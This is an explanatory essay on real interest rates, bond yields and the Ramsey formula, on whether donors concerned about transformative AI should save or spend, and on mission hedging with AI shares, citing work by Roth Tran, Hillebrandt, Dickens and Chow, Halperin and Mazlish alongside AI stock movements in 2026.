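# Real interest rates and investment returns before transformative AI, and whether to save or spend

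## Real interest rates and the choice between spending now and later

A real interest rate is an interest rate minus inflation. It measures how much more a saver can buy next year by not spending this year. Since 2023 economists have argued about how real interest rates should change if people come to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly accelerates economic growth, automates most human labour, or threatens human survival. The argument matters to forecasters, who would like to infer investors' beliefs about AI from the bond market, and to people with money to give away.

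A donor who holds a million dollars and expects transformative AI within several years can spend the money now, or lend it out and spend a larger sum later. In ten years, the million would grow to about $1.1 million at a real interest rate of 1%, or about $1.63 million at 5%. The downside of waiting is harder to estimate than this gain, because by then AI may have killed everyone or made the world so rich that another million dollars hardly matters.

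A thirty-year real interest rate also reflects what millions of people expect over the next thirty years, because their expectations affect how much they save and borrow. If many of them shared the donor's view of AI, today's rate should be different.

### Bond prices and real yields

Banks and governments normally quote nominal interest rates, which are not adjusted for inflation. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 5% gets $105 back, but if prices have risen 3% in that time, the $105 buys only what about $102 bought a year earlier, so the real rate was about 2%.

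A bond is a loan that investors can resell. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity, the date of the final repayment. Prices and yields move in opposite directions. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, gives the example of a ten-year US government bond that is bought for $1,000 and pays 3%, or $30 a year. If market rates fall to 2% a year later, the bond pays more than new ones do, so buyers bid its price up to $1,082. Whoever pays that price earns 2% a year over the remaining nine years. If market rates rise to 4% instead, the price falls to $925, and the new owner earns 4% a year.

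Measuring a real yield requires a bond that inflation cannot erode. The US government has sold such bonds, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities or TIPS, since January 1997, according to the US Treasury's *History of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*. They now come in terms of five, ten and thirty years. The government adjusts the principal, the sum it owes, in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted sum, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*. If the principal starts at $1,000, the fixed rate is 2% and prices rise by 10%, the government then owes $1,100 and pays $22 a year rather than $20. This preserves the lender's purchasing power, so the yield on TIPS is a real interest rate.

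Real yields can be negative. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, an example from a January 2023 essay by the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. A buyer who holds the bond for all fifty years will get back about 30 pence of purchasing power for each pound invested.

Long-term yields today depend on investors' beliefs about the 2050s. A bond that pays an inflation-proof $1,000 in thirty years, and nothing before that, costs $552 at a real yield of 2% and $412 at 3%. That is a quarter less, whereas the same rise in yields would take less than 1% off the price of a one-year bond. Investors who will pay only $412 must care less about having money in thirty years than investors who will pay $552, perhaps because they expect to be rich by then or doubt that they will be alive.

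Andrews and Farboodi (2026) formalize this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The price of a bond that pays one dollar in *h* years is E[M], where M is the "stochastic discount factor", the value investors place today on a dollar in one particular future, and E is the average over all the futures they think possible, weighted by probability. M is large in futures where people are poor, small where they are rich, and zero where nobody is left to spend the dollar. The bond's yield is E[M]^(−1/h) − 1, so a higher average M means a lower yield. Share prices are harder to interpret. A safe bond's payment is fixed, but a share's price depends on the profits investors expect from the company as well as on M, and an outsider cannot easily tell which of these has changed.

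Comparing yields across maturities can also help show when investors expect an upheaval. Suppose ten-year real bonds yield 1.5% and thirty-year ones yield 2.5%. For the longer bond to average 2.5%, it must in effect pay about 3% a year from the eleventh year to the thirtieth. An upheaval that investors expect only after the first decade would affect the thirty-year yield but barely change the ten-year one.

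TIPS yields are an imperfect measure of all this. Long bonds carry a term premium, extra yield that compensates holders for uncertainty about future rates. TIPS are also harder to trade quickly than ordinary government bonds, and they include a little insurance against deflation because the Treasury never repays less than the original principal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, judge these distortions to be fairly small, and probably smaller than the errors of the older method, which subtracts an estimate of expected inflation from a nominal yield. In September 2023, for instance, US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.7%. Using past inflation as the estimate would therefore have given a real rate one percentage point lower than using the professional forecast.

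### What sets the real rate

Why should a real interest rate be 3%, say, rather than zero or 10%? The usual answer goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928. It starts from a household deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year. The household gives up a dollar of consumption now and gets 1 + r dollars back. It has no reason to change its plans when

u′(c₀) = (1 + r) · e^(−ρ−m) · E[u′(c₁)]

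Here u′ is marginal utility, the benefit of one more dollar of consumption, which shrinks as a person gets richer. Consumption is c₀ this year and c₁ next year. The left side is the benefit a household gives up by lending, and the right side is the benefit it gains. If the gain is larger, households lend more, and the extra savings push r down until the two sides match.

Even if consumption never changed and nobody died, people might still value a benefit less just because it comes later. Economists call this pure time preference and write its rate as ρ. If $100 now is as good to people as $101 next year, ρ is 1%. The interest rate, r, equals ρ in this case, so it is also 1%.

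Suppose people also face a yearly chance m of dying. A lender with a 1% chance of dying within the year might never use the repayment, and so will want about 1 percentage point more interest. Chow and colleagues give an extreme case in which there is a 50% chance that humanity is extinct next year, and incomes otherwise stay the same. A person who borrows $10 should then be indifferent only if the loan requires paying back $20, an interest rate of 100%, since half the time no one will be there to pay. For small risks, the rate rises roughly one for one with the risk, so it is approximately r = ρ + m.

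Many writers fold m into ρ, because equal changes in the two have the same effect on the rate. A donor has reason to keep them apart, because time preference is a matter of taste or ethics, while the chance of death is a matter of fact. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014), in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, report that many of them, though not all, agree with Ramsey that it is indefensible to discount the welfare of later generations, except perhaps for the chance that those generations never exist. On that view, ρ is zero and m remains. They cite Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, which put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century.

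Expected growth in consumption, g, also raises the real interest rate. The size of the effect depends on γ, which measures how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ%. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ = 1 and a quarter as much when γ = 2. People who expect to be richer next year would therefore like to spend some of next year's income now. Moving spending from richer times to poorer ones, by saving or borrowing, is called consumption smoothing. But when everyone expects to be richer, many want to borrow and few want to lend, so the rate rises until borrowing and lending balance, which gives r = ρ + m + γg.

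The growth term has a large effect over long periods. Arrow and colleagues point out that if consumption grows 1.3% a year, people in two hundred years will consume more than thirteen times as much as people today. With γ = 2, an extra dollar would then do each of them about 1/175 as much good as it does a person today.

Economists disagree about the value of γ. Its inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, describes how readily people shift spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues give the usual range for this elasticity as 0.2 to 2, which implies a γ between 0.5 and 5. With 2% growth, the growth term could add from 1 to 10 percentage points to the real rate.

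Last, let growth be uncertain. Suppose next year's consumption will be either 10% above this year's or 10% below, with equal odds, and γ = 1. In the good year an extra dollar is worth 1/1.1 = 0.91 of its value today, and in the bad year 1/0.9 = 1.11. The average is 1.01, although average consumption has not changed at all. The bad year raises the value of a dollar by more than the good year lowers it, so people save more against it. This precautionary saving takes about one percentage point off the interest rate. If the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the full formula is

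r = ρ + m + γg − ½γ²σ²

Strictly, g is the average of the logarithm of growth, which is slightly lower than the growth of average consumption when the future is uncertain. In the example with the 10% swings, half of the fall in the rate comes from a lower g and half from the σ term.

In ordinary times the σ term is tiny. Arrow and colleagues use US consumption from 1889 to 1978, which grew by 1.8% a year with a standard deviation of 3.6%. With ρ at zero and γ at 2, the σ term lowers the rate from 3.6% to 3.34%. The risk of catastrophe has a larger effect. They cite work by Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang on the risk of events such as another Great Depression or nuclear terrorism, which could lower the rate by a further 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points if γ is 2. This risk lowers the rate because an extra dollar would be worth more to people left poor by a disaster, which encourages saving. The risk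 of a disaster that kills everyone enters through m instead and raises the rate.

In a quiet economy with ρ = 1%, γ = 1, g = 2%, and m and σ close to zero, the real interest rate is r = 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%.

That is higher than real bond yields have often been. With growth of 1.8%, Chow and colleagues get 2.8%, but the thirty-year US real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They attribute the gap to the model's simplicity, a known problem, and note that adding precautionary saving would narrow it. So the formula is a better guide to which way the rate should move when beliefs change than to its level. It also works better over long horizons than short ones. Because prices and wages adjust slowly, a central bank can hold real rates above or below the natural rate for a few years at a time. The natural rate, or r*, is the short-term real rate that would hold once temporary disturbances have passed.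 High real rates slow growth in such periods, but over decades the causation runs from growth to rates.

### Market beliefs and the saver's test

Inferring beliefs from yields also requires assuming the efficient market hypothesis, under which the price of an asset already incorporates all public information about it. Nobody should then expect to make money systematically by trading on that information. The price may well turn out to be wrong, but nobody can tell beforehand whether it is too high or too low.

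Chow and colleagues think this is a reasonable starting point, but they concede the economist Eugene Fama's 1970 point that nobody can test the hypothesis by itself. To call a price wrong, one needs a theory of the right price, and when the two disagree, either could be wrong. A low thirty-year yield might mean that investors foresee no upheaval, that they are mistaken, or that the formula leaves out something important.

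In the simplest case, a donor does more good by waiting if their money grows faster than the good done per dollar declines. Suppose the million earns a real 3% a year and grows to $1.34 million after ten years. If the good a dollar can do falls by 1% a year, the larger sum will do about 22% more good than the million would do today. If it falls by 5% a year, the larger sum will do about 20% less. With that 5% decline, the donor would need to earn about 5.3% a year for waiting to do as much good as spending now, and this is called the break-even return.

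Whether a donor should save or spend therefore depends on how the donor differs from other investors. In the quiet economy above, savers earn 3%, of which one percentage point compensates them for impatience and two for the fact that they will be richer. A donor who has no pure time preference and wants to help people whose consumption also grows by 2% a year, with γ = 1, breaks even at about 2%, and so gains by waiting when the market rate is 3%. If the donor also believes, unlike other investors, that humanity has a 2% chance of dying out each year, the break-even return rises to about 4%, and the donor should spend. Chow and colleagues add that someone whose own discount rate exceeds the market rate should consider borrowing to give now. They contrast this with the "patient philanthropy" of the economist Philip Trammell, in which donors with a zero discount rate save for a very long time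 because the market more than compensates them for waiting. Both conclusions come from comparing the donor's discount rate with the market rate. A fuller calculation would have to account for how both returns and the uses of money depend on how AI turns out.

The calculation also depends on which return is used, since people use "the return on savings" to mean different things. The formula above describes the risk-free rate, the return on an asset that is certain to pay. Shares have earned far more. From 1900 onwards, US shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation, against 1.6% for bonds and 0.5% for Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government. The trade publication Investment Officer reports these figures from the database of Marsh, Staunton and Dimson (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook*. At those rates, a million dollars would grow in ten years to $1.9 million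 in shares or $1.05 million in bills. The donor with a break-even return of 5.3% would wait if the money were in shares and spend if it were in bills.

That comparison makes shares look better than they are, though. The equity premium, the extra return that shares are expected to earn over the risk-free rate, compensates investors for bearing risk. In a century of US data, those risks mostly turned out well, but investors in Russia suffered permanent losses. Arrow and colleagues also note that the standard theory's formula, with its uncertainty term, explains the premium poorly.

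The return on productive capital is what one more machine or data centre adds to output in a year, after wear and tear. US government guidelines from 2003 put the pretax real return on private investment at 7%, and the rate at which society discounts future consumption at 3%. Because of taxes and risk, savers can safely earn less than the return on capital.

Expectations of AI could make these returns diverge, even if they might ordinarily rise and fall together. Maresca (2025), an economist at New York University, built a model in which interest rates diverge from the return on capital because households accept lower productive returns in exchange for the strategic value of owning wealth. In a later model by Maresca, described in an abstract that appears in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while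 the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the equity premium widens from 6% to over 20%. Under those conditions, a donor who held safe bonds would gain almost nothing by waiting, while one who held shares could expect to have about six times as much money after ten years.

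## 2017 to 2022: holding assets that gain when a problem grows

An asset that gains in futures where money does more good can be worth holding even if it earns less on average than an index fund. Mission hedging means holding assets that gain when the problem a donor works on gets worse. For example, a donor who worries about AI might buy shares in AI companies to have more to give if AI arrives quickly. Mission-correlated investing is the broader term for trying to have more money when money does more good, which sometimes means holding assets that gain when the problem eases.

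### Oil shares for a climate charity

The idea came out of the debate over whether universities and foundations should sell their oil shares. Some endowments divest from companies they object to. Others keep a "firewall" between investment and charity and look for the best return. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2017) argued that both overlook the option of buying more of an objectionable company than an ordinary investor would. A foundation that fights lung cancer might buy extra tobacco shares so that it would have more to spend if smoking spread.

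In her model a foundation divides its endowment among several assets. A shock then changes both the returns on those assets and the level of some bad activity, such as smoking, and the foundation spends all it has on reducing that activity. Roth Tran asks what happens if the foundation moves a little money from asset k to asset j beforehand. For each dollar moved, the expected benefit changes by

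E[U_A] · E[r_j − r_k] + (β_j − β_k) · Cov(U_A, r_m − r_f) + Cov(U_A, ε_j − ε_k)

Here U_A is the benefit of the foundation having one more dollar, r_j and r_k are the returns on the two assets, r_m is the return on the whole market, and r_f is the risk-free rate. An asset's β measures how strongly it moves with the market, and ε is the part of its return specific to the company. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two things tend to be high together.

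The expression starts with the ordinary preference for higher returns. The β term matters to a foundation whose needs depend on the economy. A job-training charity, for example, needs money most in recessions, so it should avoid shares that crash in them. The ε term, which represents company-specific risk, is the reason for mission hedging. Ordinary investors diversify to remove this risk because it earns them no extra return, but a foundation may want it if the company prospers when a dollar does the most good.

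That requires U_A to rise as the problem grows, and Roth Tran describes two ways this could happen. Damage can accelerate, as when the last piece of a species' habitat matters more than the first. The remedy can also be proportional to the problem, as when an advertising campaign persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit and so helps more people when there are more smokers. If each increase in the problem does the same damage and the remedy removes a fixed amount regardless of the problem's size, U_A does not rise and there is nothing to hedge.

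In early 2018 Hauke Hillebrandt took up Roth Tran's idea in an essay and a talk for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He imagined a climate charity with $1 million. If the world warms by only 1°C, people have burned less oil than expected, and oil shares earn the charity $10,000. If it warms by 4°C, they earn $60,000. An ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 either way. If both outcomes are equally likely, the oil shares earn $15,000 less on average. But Hillebrandt supposed that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild case and 100 in the severe one. On average, the earnings from oil shares would then pay for 3,050 years of healthy life, and those from the ordinary portfolio for 2,750.

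The result in this example depends on the tenfold rise in effectiveness. With the same returns, the oil shares come out ahead only if severe warming makes money more than four times as effective. If warming only doubles money's effectiveness, the ordinary portfolio does better, at 750 years to 650.

Hillebrandt thought that AI might be the best application of this strategy. People who fund AI safety are often confident that they will stick with the cause, and they can easily buy shares in technology companies. He suggested holding companies that might speed up dangerous AI and giving the profits to groups that work against the danger. He thought the strategy suits a gradual transition better than a sudden one, because the shares have to gain while there is still time to spend the money. He added that share prices and the usefulness of money might rise together at first, but that the shares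 might keep rising after it is too late for money to help.

The shares might not gain at all. Kit Harris, who commented on the essay, pointed out that an asset's price can often move either way when a cause becomes more urgent. For example, oil production can rise because demand grows, which raises prices, or because a new field opens, which lowers them. Similarly, AI could advance quickly while competition keeps AI companies' profits low.

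In an interview with the American Economic Association, Roth Tran called hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university with broad aims has no single problem to hedge against. A donor willing to switch from AI to malaria next year is in a similar position, and has more use for the highest return than for a hedge.

### When is money most useful?

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. A hedge made of AI shares pays $1.60 per dollar invested if AI comes early and $0.40 if it comes late. A plain asset pays $1 in both cases. Both investments pay $1 on average, so a donor who thought only of money would have no reason to prefer the hedge.

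If a dollar does one unit of good when AI comes late and three when it comes early, the hedge yields 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 units in the early case and 0.4 in the late one, an average of 2.6. The plain asset averages 2.0. If a dollar does only half a unit of good in the early case, the plain asset does better, averaging 0.75 units compared with 0.6 for the hedge.

The difference is a covariance. If R is what an asset pays and V is the good each dollar does, then

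E[R · V] = E[R] · E[V] + Cov(R, V)

In the example the covariance is +0.6 when early money is three times as useful and −0.15 when it is half as useful. *When to diversify?*, an essay from late 2022, divides the covariance by the average usefulness of a dollar and calls the result a "mission-correlated return", which a donor can add to the financial return. Here it would be +30% or −20%. Realistic numbers are far smaller. If AI shares have a volatility of 25% a year, the usefulness of money has a volatility of 15%, and the correlation between them is 0.3, the mission-correlated return is 0.3 × 15% × 25%, or about 1.1% a year. (Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly changes.)

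So far we have assumed that the good done is proportional to the money spent, which is reasonable for a small donor. A large donor has diminishing returns and should not put everything in the hedge. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, and early money is three times as useful as late money, the best plan is to put 83% in the hedge. The donor then has $1.50 in the early case and $0.50 in the late one, the same three-to-one ratio as the usefulness of money. If early money is half as useful as late money, the same donor should sell the hedge short, betting that its price will fall.

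AI safety could fit either case. If AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so a donor's project is less likely to duplicate what someone else would have done. But there will be less time to turn money into research, and perhaps no amount of research will be enough.

### Dickens's model

Roth Tran showed that some foundations should hedge but not by how much. In 2022 Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charity, tried to put numbers on it, first in general and then for AI. His donor cares about wealth, W, and about a "mission target", b, which for AI is the amount of AI progress. The donor's utility is

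U(W, b) = b · W^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), with γ greater than 1

As with households, γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as the budget grows. When γ = 2, the utility function is −b/W. Utility falls with more AI progress and rises with more money, but it can never exceed zero, the point at which the donor has solved the whole problem. An extra dollar does b/W² of good, so it does twice as much when b is twice as large.

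Dickens's model assumes that money becomes more useful in proportion to AI progress. He compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might be the one that prevents disaster. Someone else would probably have drawn the same idea later if AI is far off, but fewer draws remain if it is near, so a donor who pays for one now makes more difference. He admits he had no strong justification for the function and considers it a weak point of the model.

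He also considered two others. In the first, AI goes well if researchers have done enough work by the time it arrives, and badly otherwise. Extra research then matters only if the total would have fallen just short. Faster progress might put the goal out of reach and make money less useful, which would be a reason to hold fewer AI shares than usual. In the second, "compound-until-AGI" (artificial general intelligence), savings grow until AI arrives, so early arrival also gives the hedge less time to grow. Dickens found no plausible inputs that made this version favour moving money into AI shares, and he thought it might be the more accurate one. His more favourable results all come from the proportional function.

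With that function, the best size for a hedge has a simple formula. Take a hedge that moves independently of the donor's other investments and earns nothing on average, such as a basket of AI shares combined with a bet against the general market. Putting a share w of one's wealth into it brings a benefit of w · ρ · σ_b · σ_h, where ρ is its correlation with AI progress, σ_b the volatility of AI progress and σ_h the volatility of the hedge. The cost is the added risk, ½ · γ · w² · σ_h². The benefit exceeds the cost by most when

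w = ρ · σ_b / (γ · σ_h)

With a correlation of 0.3, volatilities of 15% and 25%, and γ = 1.5, the donor should put 12% of their wealth into the hedge. Over a wide range of inputs for various causes, Dickens found that the hedge should make up between 1.7% and 29% of a portfolio, and that it raised expected utility by at most 0.3%.

Dickens estimated the volatility of AI progress from three proxies. The revenue of US industries from 1973 to 2013 had an average volatility of 17.6%, and scores on machine-learning benchmarks from 1985 to 2019 had a volatility of 15.4%. Metaculus forecasts of when AGI will arrive gave 4% to 9%, depending on whether he measured changes over time or disagreement between forecasters. Forecasts are the closest of the three to what a donor cares about, but he had very little data on them.

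Dickens found a correlation of only 0.21 between revenue and share returns across industries, and it fell to 0.04 once he subtracted the movement of the whole market. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark scores, hardly more than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies of every kind. Dickens guessed that choosing investments carefully might raise the correlation to 0.4, and took 0.5 as the upper limit. The figures are rough, because he had about a dozen yearly observations for semiconductors and the estimates changed a good deal when he changed the starting year.

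Donors also have to compare a hedge with what else the money could earn. Dickens assumed that they could use leverage, borrowing at 2% to invest more, until volatility reached 30%. He considered two ordinary portfolios. The first was the global market portfolio, which holds the world's shares and bonds. The second, which he expected to earn more, was a "factor portfolio" that favours cheap shares and those that have recently risen.

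| Investment | Expected return | Volatility | Expected return with leverage, at 30% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global market portfolio | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | about 8% |

AI shares therefore start about 4 percentage points behind the global portfolio and 11 behind the factor portfolio. This is partly because a basket of similar companies carries a lot of risk for its return, which leaves investors less room to borrow.

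Dickens then asked where a donor should put the next dollar, assuming that donors' existing money was half in well-diversified investments and half in "legacy" assets, such as a founder's shares in their own company. Hedging was worse than the factor portfolio, even with optimistic inputs. Whether it was better than the global market portfolio depended on the volatility of AI progress and on the correlation. The correlation had to be at least 0.25 at 20% volatility, 0.3 at 15%, and 0.5 at 10%. Below 10%, no plausible correlation was enough. Volatility multiplied by correlation is roughly 5% at each threshold. Dickens's data on semiconductor shares and benchmark scores gave a correlation of 0.17 and a volatility of 15.4%, for a product of 2.6%, about half of what hedging would need.

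Whether to hedge depends largely on whether a donor can use leverage. A donor who cannot borrow cannot turn the global portfolio's 5% into 12%, and Dickens thought that such a donor probably should hedge on the margin, since in his table AI shares without leverage earn more than the global portfolio. His general model suggested that donors who cannot borrow should not hedge, because in that model the hedge earned nothing on average and displaced a productive investment. For most small donors, the answer therefore depends on whether AI shares can match the return of the alternatives. Overall, Dickens thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not hedge on the margin.

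### The cost of concentration

Another drawback of concentrated investments is that their larger swings reduce compound growth. An investment that gains 15% one year and loses 15% the next ends up about 2% down. One that gains 30% and then loses 30% ends up 9% down, although both have an average yearly return of zero. As a rule of thumb, compound growth equals the average yearly return minus half the square of the volatility.

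A global portfolio with a volatility of 15% and compound growth of 5% has an average yearly return of about 6.1%. If AI shares have the same average return but a volatility of 30%, they compound at only 1.6%. After twenty years, $1 million would typically grow to $2.65 million in the global portfolio and $1.38 million in AI shares.

The two investments differ in their typical result but produce the same amount of money on average, because a few enormous gains in AI shares make up for many poor results. A small donor whose dollars always do the same amount of good should care about the average, but a large donor, whose tenth billion does less good than the first, should care more about the typical result.

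Dickens applied this correction to Jonas Vollmer's spreadsheet estimating the value of an AI hedge. Vollmer had assumed that money would be ten times as useful if AI came soon, and had found that hedging was worth an extra 2% a year. With the lower compound growth, hedging instead cost 1.1% a year. But Dickens calculated that if money were a hundred times as useful in the early case, hedging would be worth an extra 24% a year even after the correction. The result can easily depend more on guesses about the usefulness of money, which nobody has measured, than on the financial estimates.

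### A hedge or a bet

Many people who buy AI shares for charitable reasons expect them to beat the market, which is a different argument. A hedger can believe that the market has priced AI shares correctly. The shares are still worth having, on this view, because they pay off when money is most useful. A donor who thinks investors underestimate AI is making a bet, and would want the shares even if the profits were going towards a yacht. (An unusually high equity premium, which some later models predict, would reward all shareholders, whether or not the market had made a mistake.)

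Whether AI shares beat the market can easily matter more than how well they work as a hedge. Dickens assumed a correlation of 0.2 and AI volatility of 10%, which are unfavourable to hedging, and found that AI shares would need to beat the stock market by only 1 percentage point a year to be a better choice than the global market portfolio. To be a better choice than the factor portfolio, they would need to beat the stock market by 10 points a year, or by 3 with inputs that favour hedging.

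Even a donor who is right about AI wins the bet only if progress is gradual enough for the shares to rise before the transition is over, listed companies capture the profits, and the donor has time to sell and to spend the proceeds well. Dickens once estimated a 35% chance that the transition would be slow enough for donors to spend most of their money, and suspected that this was too high. He gave a 60% chance that AI safety donors should not hold extra AI shares for any reason, which is lower than his 70% against hedging because the market might be underrating AI.

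### Does buying AI shares help AI companies?

Someone who fears AI might hesitate to own the companies that build it. Buying shares can push up their price, which lets the company raise money more cheaply and spend more on the activity the donor opposes. The usual reply is that most share purchases give the company nothing, since the money goes to the seller, but this leaves out the effect on the share price.

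Roth Tran reviewed the evidence on each step. A 2009 study by Antti Petajisto found that a company's share price rises by up to 3% when the company joins the S&P 500 and index funds have to buy its shares. Studies of the boycott of companies in apartheid South Africa found conflicting evidence on whether it moved share prices. Companies also seem to respond only weakly to share price changes that don't reflect a change in their business. In a model by Robert Heinkel and colleagues, a polluter cleaned up only if at least 20% of its investors had environmental concerns. Roth Tran noted that 20% of the US stock market in 2015 was worth $5 trillion. The average foundation that had joined a campaign to divest from fossil fuels had $116 million.

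*When to diversify?* reports an estimate from the Total Portfolio Project, which studies investing for altruists, that each extra dollar invested in an average listed US company makes the company about three cents larger. The effect is smaller for the largest companies. At three cents per dollar, a donor who bought $1 million of AI shares would add at most $30,000 to the companies' size, and could give away far more than that if the hedge paid off.

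The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that divestment works reasonably well. Dickens left the effect of divestment out of his model but thought it might be large enough to outweigh the benefit of hedging. Hillebrandt warned against investing in companies that would struggle to find other backers, such as start-ups seeking seed money.

The same warning applies to new shares, because the company receives the money. By September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, was seeking up to $100 billion from a stock market listing, as the Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported in *深夜全线跳水，AI芯片重大变数，后市怎么走？* (2026). A donor who buys shares in such an offering helps to pay for AI development directly, while one who buys them from another investor a week later does so only through the share price. Roth Tran suggests that hedgers who worry about helping the bad activity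 choose companies whose shares move with it but which cannot do much to increase it. These will usually be weaker hedges.

### AI shares up to December 2026

When Dickens collected his data in April 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI about 22 years away. Forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier, and AI shares have risen, as a hedger would want. The Nasdaq Composite, a US index dominated by technology companies, closed at 24,187 on 4 December 2026 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026), about 2.3 times its level at the end of 2022. But the S&P 500 rose by about 90% over the same period, so ordinary investors got much of the gain too. A single long rise is also weak evidence of a dependable correlation, because any two things that rose over those four years will seem to have moved together.

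The autumn of 2026 is more informative, because share prices moved sharply in response to specific news. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. In weekend trading the next day, the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 2% and several other chip companies by 3% to 5%, according to Securities Times. A hedger should expect such shares to fall if AI is going to arrive later. But some of the analysts Securities Times quoted thought a slower pace could help the industry by giving companies more time to earn money from what they had already built.

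A much larger fall followed the US midterm elections on 3 November, when voters passed most of 41 ballot measures to slow the building of data centres (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Two days after the vote, the S&P 500 fell by 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost 9% during the day and an index of chip companies as much as 11.2%, and that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, had by then lost half or more of their value in a month. It also cites the bank UBS's estimate that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the US in 2028.

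For some donors, this was not a failure of the hedge. If limits on data centres delay transformative AI, the world has moved towards the late case in the two-state example, where the hedge is supposed to pay $0.40. A donor who thinks money is most useful when AI comes early then has less money, but also less urgent uses for it.

A donor who funds work on AI policy may see it differently. Once voters and legislators are ready to regulate, there are bills to draft and regulators to advise, so a dollar may do more good than it did a year earlier. For that donor, the hedge lost value just when donations could do more good, and the example with the negative covariance fits better. The same would happen if a frightening accident made safety work more urgent and also led to strict regulation. Soon after Hillebrandt published his essay, a reader objected that a scandal could lower the price of AI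 shares. Hillebrandt replied that investors would mostly ignore a scandal unless it affected the companies' ability to build better AI, and pointed out that investors had not abandoned self-driving cars after fatal crashes. The losses of November 2026 suggest that politics can affect that ability, or at least investors' expectations of it.

Other losses had little to do with the speed of AI progress. CoreWeave and similar companies had been struggling to raise money since US interest rates rose in late summer, according to Reuters. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. According to Xinhua, news also emerged that day that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below its target. Slow sales might indicate slower progress, but a late filing is unrelated to when transformative AI will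 arrive. Such events weaken a hedge's correlation with AI progress, which was already a weakness of hedging in Dickens's model.

The reverse also happened. On 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model because of safety concerns (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The next day the Nasdaq rose by 1.3% and Nvidia by 2.7% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter, or paid more attention to that day's business news.

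Returns also depended heavily on which shares an investor held. On the day after the election, the power company Vistra fell by 14% and Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres, fell by 13%, while some of the largest technology companies rose, Gioino reported. ChinaTechNews.com's *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026) reports that by late November the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, had come close to a bear market (a fall of 20% from its peak) before it rebounded. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reports that long-term government bond yields hardly moved in the first week of the sell-off, so holding these bonds alongside the shares would have helped little that week.

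A donor also has to consider what other donors own. *When to diversify?* appeared soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose wealth had been a major source of funding for effective altruism. When a company that holds much of a cause's wealth fails, good projects go without funding and each remaining dollar does more good, but anyone who kept their charitable savings in the same company has nothing left to give. The essay therefore advises most donors to hold assets that move as little as possible with those of other donors, which may mean owning fewer technology shares than an ordinary investor does. If the main funders of AI safety already have their fortunes in AI companies, a small donor who buys AI shares as a hedge will be short of money when they are.

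## 2023: why expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates

Share prices respond to beliefs about AI, but also to ballot measures, late accounts and the cost of borrowing. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at government bonds instead. They argued in the essay *AGI and the EMH* (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis) that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, whether they thought it would enrich humanity or destroy it. Rates were low, so either investors did not expect transformative AI that soon or they were making an expensive mistake. Chow and colleagues turned the essay into an academic paper that November and were still revising it in June 2026.

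### Why wealth and extinction have the same effect

If AI does what people want, Chow and colleagues assume that the world economy would grow by 30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as now, a benchmark from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson. Incomes would double in under three years. If bond buyers expect to share in this growth, and to value an extra dollar less once they are rich, they will smooth their consumption by saving less and borrowing more now, which raises the real interest rate. In the Ramsey formula, with ρ = 1% and γ = 1, the real rate rises from 3% to 31% if growth is certain to jump from 2% to 30%.

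Fear that AI will kill everyone raises the rate through m, the yearly chance of death in the Ramsey formula. Someone with a fatal illness might still save for their children, but extinction would kill the children too, which removes that reason to save. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

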